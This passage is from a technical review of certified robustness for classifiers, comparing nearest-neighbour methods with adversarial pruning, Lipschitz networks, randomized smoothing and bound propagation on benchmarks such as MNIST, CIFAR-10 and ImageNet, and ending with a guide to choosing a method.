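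The diabetes results are misleading. At a setting of 0.3, the mean radius rose by a factor of 4.7, the largest gain among the nine datasets. But the accuracy was 66 per cent, exactly what a constant classifier achieves on this test set. In the paper's three-neighbour results, the rule predicted a single label at 0.5 and was also right 66 per cent of the time. Nearly all the gain in radius could therefore come from the classifier becoming nearly constant. A user cannot detect this from the mean radius over correctly classified inputs, but can by comparing certified robust accuracy with that of a constant classifier.

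The same experiments provide exact measurements for Robust 1-NN, which the 2018 paper lacked. At a setting of 0.3, Robust 1-NN doubled the mean radius on half moons but raised it by only 6 per cent on MNIST, where adversarial pruning raised it by 39 per cent. Adversarial pruning gave a larger mean radius on five of the nine datasets and the same radius on the other four, probably because Robust 1-NN had few or no protected points there and so deleted the same points. The authors attribute the difference to adversarial pruning's better target, which is plausible, but these ratios compare only radii and do not show which method lost more accuracy. Adversarial training made 1-NN less robust than it was with no defence on eight of the nine datasets.

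The measured radii might have been larger if pruning and classification had used the same distance. The experiments pruned by maximum-coordinate distance, but the classifier apparently chose neighbours by Euclidean distance. With 25 features, a gap of 0.3 between classes then guarantees a maximum-coordinate radius of only 0.15/√25 = 0.03 at each remaining training point, compared with 0.15 if both steps use maximum-coordinate distance. A user who controls both choices can avoid this by pruning and classifying with the distance used to limit the attacker.

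### Which methods converge to the most astute classifier

The 2020 paper by Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri gives the proof that adversarial pruning lacked. It covers classifiers in which each training point votes with a weight that depends on the input's location, such as nearest neighbours, kernel classifiers and histograms. If the classes are more than 2r apart, the astuteness of these classifiers approaches the best possible value as long as distant training points lose their influence, even at altered inputs. More precisely, if an attacker can move an input by up to a, and b is any distance greater than a, the attacker can choose the altered input that maximizes the total weight of training points more than b away from it. The average of this maximum must go to zero as n grows.

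For overlapping classes, they prove the same result for methods trained on the pruned data, with the condition applied to the remaining points. The k-nearest-neighbour rule meets this condition whenever k/n goes to zero. Even k = 1 is therefore enough after pruning, which removes the overlap that would otherwise make a fixed k fail.

Kernel classifiers meet the condition if their weights fall fast enough with distance. Gaussian weights do, but weights that fall as a power of the distance may not. Suppose a tenth of the data sit at −1 with one label and the rest sit at 1 with the other, and the weight is roughly proportional to 1/distance except very close to a training point. An input at −1 gets the right label. At −0.7, the nearby class has a total weight of 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 and the distant class has 0.9/1.7 = 0.53, so the label has already changed. The robustness radius at −1 is therefore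 0.2, however much data there is, whereas the one-nearest-neighbour classifier has a radius of 1 there.

Histograms fail because their empty cells all receive the same default label, which is wrong for one of the two classes. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested this on half moons and computed astuteness exactly for each test input. Without noise, the astuteness of one nearest neighbour at radius 0.1 approached 1 as the training set grew, while the histogram's approached 0.5. More data made the histogram's cells smaller, so a small change could move an input from an occupied cell into an empty one.

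On the noisy data, they pruned at r = 0.1 and measured astuteness at a radius of 0.09. One nearest neighbour approached 0.8 and the histogram approached 0.7. Pruning made the histogram better than it had been on the clean data. These results support the theory in two dimensions. The theorems do not specify how large n must be, so a user whose data has 784 coordinates cannot use them to check whether the training set is big enough.

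### Dropping the single radius

A single preset radius can suit one part of the data and not another. In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri consider data in which two differently labelled groups lie close together and a third lies far from both. For example, inputs at 0 and 11 might have label 1, and inputs at 1 might have label 0. No classifier can be correct and robust at both 0 and 1 for a radius above 0.5, so with a preset radius of 0.6 it must fail at one of them. A radius of 0.4 is achievable for all three groups, but it is much smaller than the radius of 5 achievable at 11.

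Their alternative target is the neighbourhood-optimal classifier, which gives each possible input its Bayes-optimal label and any other location the label of the closest possible input. In the example, its boundaries are at 0.5 and 6, so the radius is 0.5 at the inputs 0 and 1, and 5 at the input 11.

They prove that this classifier is as accurate as the Bayes-optimal one even when an attacker can move each input anywhere within its own region, as defined in the previous section. They also prove that no equally accurate classifier can have strictly larger regions at every input, though one may have larger regions at some inputs and smaller regions at others. Nearest neighbours reach this target without pruning if k grows faster than log n but more slowly than n. Histograms again fail to reach it because of their empty cells.

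Meeting this target never reduces accuracy, but it does not guarantee a useful radius. With the sine-wave labels, the label probability completes a full wave every r/2, so no input is more than r/8 from the nearest change of label. An input's region reaches at most half that far, r/16. A method can therefore be perfectly neighbourhood consistent here and still have zero astuteness at r. The most astute classifier at a fixed radius remains the better target for anyone who has to guarantee that radius.

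The objection to a single radius also applies only partly to pruning, because the gap sets a minimum distance between the classes and leaves larger distances unchanged. In the three-group example, pruning with a gap of 0.8 deletes nothing, and the one-nearest-neighbour classifier then has the same radii as the neighbourhood-optimal classifier. Pruning does harm only when the gap is too wide, which in this example means more than 1.

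### Choosing the gap

The bound g/2 − a gives a starting value for the gap g. To guarantee a radius r at inputs whose nearest remaining training point is up to a away, g must be at least 2(r + a), which is 0.3 when r = 0.1 and a = 0.05. Pruning can increase a, so the final guarantee depends on the value of a measured after pruning.

The number of points that survive pruning shows what a gap costs, and it says something about every other classifier too. Take the training points that fall in the robust regions of the most astute classifier at radius g/2 and have the right label. They already form a subset with gap g, and pruning finds the largest such subset. The share it keeps is therefore, on average, at least as large as the best astuteness that any classifier can achieve at radius g/2. If a small share survives, the radius is too ambitious for the data, whatever the model. A large share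 is weaker evidence, since close pairs may simply be missing from a small training set. (With three or more labels, the greedy method may keep fewer points than the best subset, so its share is not an upper estimate.)

Separating MNIST's 1s from its 7s by a gap of 0.3, using 25 features, left 86 per cent of the training points. A gap of 0.5 left 52 per cent. So no classifier using those features, including a neural network, is likely to exceed an astuteness of about 52 per cent at a radius of 0.25, which is hardly better than always answering with the same digit.

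The user should also compare the share of training points that pruning keeps with the share that had the most common label before pruning. In the diabetes training set, pruning kept 379 of the 568 points at a setting of 0.3 and 370 at 0.5, where the three-neighbour rule predicted only one label. When the two shares are this close, pruning has deleted nearly all the points in one class.

To choose the gap, the user can prune at several values, including zero, and compare the certified robust accuracy at the required radius on validation data. The methods for k = 1 work unchanged on the pruned set and run faster because fewer points remain. The user must leave validation and test examples out of the pruning, since removing the difficult ones would inflate the measured accuracy. If new training data arrive, the user has to prune again and recompute the certificates, because a single new point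 can change which of the old ones are kept.

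## Comparing nearest neighbours with other certified classifiers

On images, neural networks now certify far more inputs than nearest neighbours do. On CIFAR-10, a network from 2024 certifies 78.1 per cent of the test images at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), while a one-neighbour rule on pixels classifies only 35.7 per cent correctly even without an attack. Nearest neighbours are still a good choice when the intrinsic dimension d* is low, because the guarantee then needs far less data and a computer can find the exact radius.

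### The output margin of a Lipschitz network

A classification network computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. It has Lipschitz constant L if changing the input by a distance t never moves the list of scores by more than Lt. For Euclidean changes, this gives

certificate = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L).

The √2 covers the worst case, in which the highest score falls and the second-highest rises by the same amount, while the other scores stay fixed. With top scores of 1.9 and 1.2 and L = 1, the certificate is 0.7/√2 = 0.49. If changes to the input and the scores are both measured by their largest coordinate, 2 replaces √2.

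The certificate is deterministic and needs only the single pass through the network that computes the prediction. Neither d nor n appears in the formula, but the number of training points still matters because the network has to produce wide margins on inputs it has not seen.

The constant L of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. This product is usually far too large in an ordinary network to give a useful certificate, so designers give every layer a constant of at most 1, for instance by using orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths. They also train with a loss that penalises margins below √2 × r. *Lipschitz Thinking* compares the two kinds of network near one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network's margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, whereas the 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

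This design excludes some popular architectures. The attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and according to the tutorial, no known transformer has certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### The triangle bound as a Lipschitz margin

The nearest-neighbour triangle bound (m − h)/2 is a certificate of the same kind. If each class's score is the negative of the distance from x to the nearest training point of that class, the highest score is −h and the second-highest is −m, so the margin is m − h. Each distance is a 1-Lipschitz function of x, so L is at most √2 for this pair of scores, and dividing the margin by √2 × √2 = 2 gives the triangle bound.

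A one-neighbour rule is a Lipschitz classifier that needs no training. However, it cannot widen its margins, because they depend only on where the training points lie. A network can learn to ignore image differences that are irrelevant to the label, while pixel distance counts every difference.

As in the earlier examples, the triangle bound can be far too small, because the margin often shrinks much more slowly than the Lipschitz constant allows. Lipschitz networks can have the same weakness, but *Lipschitz Thinking* describes two-class networks whose score changes at a rate of exactly 1 near the boundary, where the certificate equals the true radius.

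### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that predicts by a vote. The user adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, runs the original classifier on many such copies and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p over the noise, then

certificate = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certificate is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. At p = 0.5 it is zero. This is a Lipschitz margin as well, since smoothing ensures that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the original classifier does.

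Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the user estimates it from N noisy copies and puts a lower confidence bound on p into the formula. The certificate can be wrong with a small probability that the user chooses. N also limits the radius. If all the copies receive the same label and the user accepts a failure probability of 0.001, the certified radius is 3.8σ with 100,000 copies and 2.7σ with 1,950. A larger σ raises this limit but makes the copies harder to classify.

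The vote takes a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image in 2019, and certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs took more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per image. This time does not depend on the training set size n, although the original classifier needs enough data to recognise noisy inputs. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so a deployed system must also predict by the noisy vote.

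Two recent methods reduce the computation by weakening the guarantee. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote and calibrates its predictions on separate data. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the certificate with a test that uses one noisy copy. The test is calibrated so that, on average over future inputs, it approves at most a chosen share whose prediction an attacker has changed. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, it approved 56.1 per cent of images, compared with 70.1 per cent for full smoothing. Including the vote that chooses the label, it needed 51 passes through the network instead of 2,000. Like a sample guarantee, its guarantee holds only on average over inputs, so it cannot replace a certificate for a particular input.

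### Smoothing in high dimensions

The Euclidean formula does not contain d, but the certificate covers maximum-coordinate changes only up to the Euclidean radius divided by √d. To cover changes of up to 8/255 per coordinate, a CIFAR-10 image needs a Euclidean radius of 1.74, which requires σ to be at least 0.46 even if all 100,000 noisy copies are classified the same way. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so the radius has to be 12.2 and σ at least 3.2. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise of that size hides the picture.

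Different noise does not solve this. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) prove that, for a broad class of distributions that add independent noise to each coordinate, the largest radius smoothing can certify for maximum-coordinate changes shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate, while the limit for noise drawn uniformly from a cube shrinks faster, as 1/d.

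Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove a similar limit for any noise distribution that guarantees radius r whatever the original classifier is. For 99 per cent of the pixels, the variance of the noise must be at least a constant times

d × r² × (1 − γ)/γ²,

where γ is the gap between the two highest class probabilities. The standard deviation therefore grows with √d. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proves a related limit and shows that Gaussian noise with a variance proportional to d × r² is suitable, so the lower bound has the right order in d.

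These theorems limit what smoothing can prove, not how robust a smoothed classifier is. A certificate based only on the class probabilities has to hold for the worst classifier with those probabilities, and the actual classifier may be much more robust. Greg Yang and others made this condition explicit in a third proof in 2020. Later methods are meant to get around the limit by using more information. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) names two, double sampling and reducing the dimension of the data before smoothing. It also notes that little work had addressed the problem itself rather than its theory.

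*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that Euclidean radii also shrink as the number of dimensions, d, grows. It cites a bound by Wu and colleagues, which limits the radius to 5/√d times a certain distance. The noise falls within that distance with a probability roughly equal to the winning label's. But Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate has a typical length of σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and the limit is about 5σ. The bound shrinks with d only if the total length of the noise stays fixed as coordinates are added.

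A nearest-neighbour user can avoid the conversion, because the linear programs described earlier compute the maximum-coordinate radius directly.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation follows all permitted inputs through the network at once. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, suits maximum-coordinate changes and works as follows.

1. Replace each input coordinate by the interval from r below its value to r above it.
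2. At a linear layer, compute an interval for each output. Its half-width is the sum of the input half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight.
3. At a ReLU unit, replace negative ends of the interval by zero.
4. Certify the input at r if the lower end of the predicted class's score is above the upper end of every other score.

The result is deterministic and takes about as much computation as two predictions. Each run checks whether one radius can be certified, so finding the largest certified radius takes several runs. In the second step, the interval widens with the input dimension. With 784 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and r = 0.1, its half-width is already 7.84 after one layer.

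The intervals are also wider than necessary because they don't account for dependence between units. If two hidden units equal the same input and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but its computed interval runs from −2r to 2r. Verifiers can reduce this error by using tighter bounds and by splitting the problem into cases, such as whether a given ReLU unit is active. A complete verifier will find the right answer given enough time, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

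Networks therefore have to be trained for verification. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) first train a teacher network on attacked images. They then train a second network of the same design to reproduce the teacher's predictions under attack while keeping its interval bounds narrow. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255, the teacher was 72.4 per cent accurate under a strong attack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds. The second network was 68.4 per cent accurate under attack, and the verifier certified 65.1 per cent.

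### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

The table gives certified robust accuracy, in per cent, with nearest-neighbour results from earlier sections for comparison. "Largest" means the largest change in any coordinate.

| Data | Radius | Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1, largest | Melis and colleagues' network | 99.3 | 98.5 |
| MNIST | 0.1, largest | 4,000 learned prototypes | 97.3 | 85.8 |
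| MNIST | 0.1, largest | one nearest neighbour | 96.9 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 0.3, largest | Melis and colleagues' network | 98.9 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255, largest | Melis and colleagues' network | 79.2 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, largest | Melis and colleagues' network | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, largest | SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network | 54.8 | 40.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255, largest | Melis and colleagues' network | 40.1 | 28.2 |
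| CIFAR-10 | 0.14, Euclidean | 1-Lipschitz network with generated data | – | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25, Euclidean | 800 learned prototypes per class | 49.2 | 36.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25, Euclidean | one nearest neighbour | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| ImageNet | 0.14, Euclidean | randomized smoothing | – | 56.1 |
| ImageNet | 0.14, Euclidean | 1-Lipschitz network from 2023 | – | 35.0 |

On MNIST, the trained network's certified accuracy is 20 percentage points higher than the one-nearest-neighbour rule's at the same radius. On CIFAR-10, the two results are for different Euclidean radii, but this hardly affects the comparison, because the one-nearest-neighbour rule's certified accuracy could not exceed 35.7 per cent at any radius.

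The ImageNet rows suggest that the benefits of smoothing outweigh its drawbacks on large, varied photographs, though Zargarbashi and colleagues caution that the two networks have different architectures. In the more recent *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters. They report gains of up to 8 percentage points over earlier Lipschitz networks on ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 1. They also report the best results so far on CIFAR-10, so 78.1 per cent may no longer be the record for that dataset.

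For larger changes, certified accuracy remains far below what seems possible from networks' accuracy under attack. Networks trained on attacked images and additional data keep more than 70 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of up to 8/255 per coordinate, while the best certified accuracy in the table is 40.4 per cent.

Errors in the code that computes a certificate can make a high certified figure unreliable. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference code of one Lipschitz method. In a demonstration, the code certified 98.42 per cent of MNIST test images at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance for more images than that figure allows. One common risk is the power method, which approaches a layer's Lipschitz constant from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified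 radius too large. Nearest-neighbour certificates do not depend on an estimated constant, but they still need exact search and a margin for rounding error.

### More data helps more than more computation

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert measured how certified robust accuracy depends on the amount of training data. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and tested them at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. They made proportionally more passes over smaller subsets, so that every network received the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the data raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 percentage points. More computation on a fixed dataset also helped, but much less, and the gains levelled off.

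The 5-point figure depends on the dataset and the number of training images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy started near chance and rose slowly at first, and on MNIST it flattened near the top. The full curve is therefore S-shaped, and CIFAR-10 with up to 50,000 images lies on its steep middle part.

Generated images allow a test beyond 50,000 training images. The network with 78.1 per cent used a million extra images from a diffusion model, or about 4.4 doublings of the original data. Prach and Lampert reached 62 per cent with the original data, so a gain of 5 points per doubling would give 84 per cent. The actual gain was about 3.7 points per doubling, even though the better network also had a more carefully designed training procedure. Prach and Lampert's own networks gained less and less from generated data unless they were also made larger. Generated images may also help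 less than real ones, and the model that filtered them was trained on 940 million images, so the result relies on much more data than the network itself was trained on.

Two further experiments support the view that the main limit was data rather than the network's design. In one, a 1-Lipschitz network fit the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, even at a radius of 1, but did much worse on test images. In the other, the same design reached 93.2 per cent ordinary accuracy and no certified accuracy with one loss function, and 61.7 per cent certified accuracy with another. The networks therefore had enough capacity for the 50,000 training images, though not necessarily for many more.

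Prach and Lampert offer two explanations for the steady gain per doubling. If only a few training points matter for each test input, the chance that the n-th point is one of them falls as 1/n, and the sum of these chances grows with log n. Alternatively, accuracy may improve in proportion to the fall in the distance to the nearest training point, which is also nearly linear in log n over this range. To support the second explanation, they observe that 1-Lipschitz networks do better on test images with a similar training image, at least when similarity is measured by the angle between images.

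Even if both methods depend on neighbour distances, doubling the training data can improve the network by several percentage points while barely strengthening a nearest-neighbour guarantee. This is why the earlier estimate for CIFAR-10 came to about 10³¹ images.

### One nearest neighbour against adversarial training

Hagai and Weiss make the best case for nearest neighbours on images. They compare them with TRADES, a leading form of adversarial training, rather than with certified networks. TRADES penalises a network when a small attack changes its output on a training image. Hagai and Weiss formed a two-class problem from every pair of classes within CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which gave 45 problems per dataset and 135 in total. On each CIFAR-10 problem, they tried 600 settings of TRADES and kept the one most robust to maximum-coordinate attacks.

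In the first test, the attacker could change each coordinate by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on the other datasets. In the second, the attacker could make any change with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 8.4 on the other datasets, the length of the largest change allowed in the first test. The table gives average test accuracies in per cent.

| Data | Classifier | No attack | Attack used in training | Euclidean attack |
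|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | one nearest neighbour | 75.1 | 58.8 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | tuned TRADES | 92.7 | 73.4 | 27.9 |
| MNIST | one nearest neighbour | 99.6 | 79.4 | 85.4 |
| MNIST | tuned TRADES | 99.9 | 97.1 | 0.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | one nearest neighbour | 97.4 | 72.7 | 71.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | tuned TRADES | 97.0 | 79.1 | 2.1 |

On CIFAR-10, TRADES was clearly better than the one-nearest-neighbour classifier without an attack and against the attack used in its training. Against Euclidean attacks, the nearest-neighbour classifier led by 25 percentage points. Averaged over both attacks, it scored 55.8 per cent and TRADES scored 50.6 per cent.

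These averages should also be compared with a constant classifier, which scores 50 per cent under any attack because the pairs are balanced. One nearest neighbour averages 53.0 per cent, only three points better. The standard deviation between the 45 pairs is 9.3 points, so one nearest neighbour probably did worse than a constant classifier on about a third of them. TRADES averages 27.9 per cent, far worse than a constant classifier, which supports the warning about adversarial training but is little evidence in favour of nearest neighbours.

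The Euclidean attack also differs more from the training attack than it might seem. A perturbation of length 1.74 can turn one pixel from black to white, a change 30 times larger in each colour than any used to train TRADES. On MNIST, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri found that digits become ambiguous to people at a length of 3, well below 8.4, so a good classifier should sometimes change its answer within a distance of 8.4.

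The nearest-neighbour figures for MNIST cannot be right. Every change of up to 0.3 per pixel has a Euclidean length of at most 8.4, so a rule that withstands all changes of that length on an image also withstands all changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The per-pixel figure should therefore be at least as high as the Euclidean one, but the table gives 79.4 per cent for the per-pixel attack and 85.4 per cent for the Euclidean attack. In the earlier measurements of one-neighbour rules on the pairs 3 and 5 and 0 and 8, the mean radii were also at most about 2.5, so no more than about 30 per cent of those images could have a radius of 8.4 or more. Hagai and Weiss describe their nearest-neighbour figures as exact, but those for MNIST are probably much too high, and the CIFAR-10 figures need an independent check.

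Hagai and Weiss also have other evidence for their argument. Adversarial training took 7,468 seconds on one CIFAR-10 problem, about 20,000 times as long as building the nearest-neighbour index, and its results depended heavily on the settings. A variant of TRADES that trained on both attacks reached only 28.6 per cent against the Euclidean one. When they tested 69 published CIFAR-10 networks trained against maximum-coordinate attacks, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier was more robust to Euclidean attacks than almost all of them. A defence that needs far more computation than a simple rule should at least beat it on attacks reasonably similar to those it was trained on. Hagai and Weiss do not recommend nearest neighbours on pixels for classifying images, and they expect better results from other feature spaces.

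A later study, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), tested classifiers that add up weighted similarities between an input and the training points. Without any robustness training, these were up to 40 percentage points more accurate under attack than ordinary networks on problems with many classes. On some datasets, they came close to adversarially trained networks. These are attack results, not certificates, but they also suggest that classifiers based on similarity to the training data are a useful baseline more generally.

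### Choosing a method

The choice of nearest neighbours depends on whether the covering distance a, measured on held-out inputs, is at most s − 2r. If a is twice this limit, reducing it to the limit takes 2^(d*) times as much data. In the table, "low" means that the user can realistically collect the required data, and "high" means that nobody can.

| n and d* | Radius needed | Method | Cost per input | Guarantee |
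|---|---|---|---|---|
| d* low, n up to about 60,000, clean labels | up to nearly s/2, in either distance | one nearest neighbour with exact radius | seconds | deterministic |
| d* low, n large, fast answers needed | somewhat below s/2 | prototypes, or one nearest neighbour with the hyperplane bound | about n × d steps, with n the number of stored points | deterministic |
| d* low, overlapping labels | at most half the gap left by pruning, minus a | pruning, then one nearest neighbour | as above, with fewer points | deterministic |
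| d* high, n of 50,000 or more | small Euclidean radius, such as 0.14 on CIFAR-10 | 1-Lipschitz network | one pass | deterministic, if L is a true upper bound |
| d* high, large existing network | Euclidean, up to about 3.8σ | randomized smoothing | 2,000 to 100,000 passes | fails with a chosen small probability |
| d* high, n of 50,000 or more | small change in every coordinate | network trained for bound propagation, or a network that is 1-Lipschitz in that distance | from one or two passes to many minutes with a complete verifier | deterministic |
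| d* high, n small | any useful radius | no method is dependable; compare a trained network with one nearest neighbour and a constant answer | depends on the method | often too small to use |
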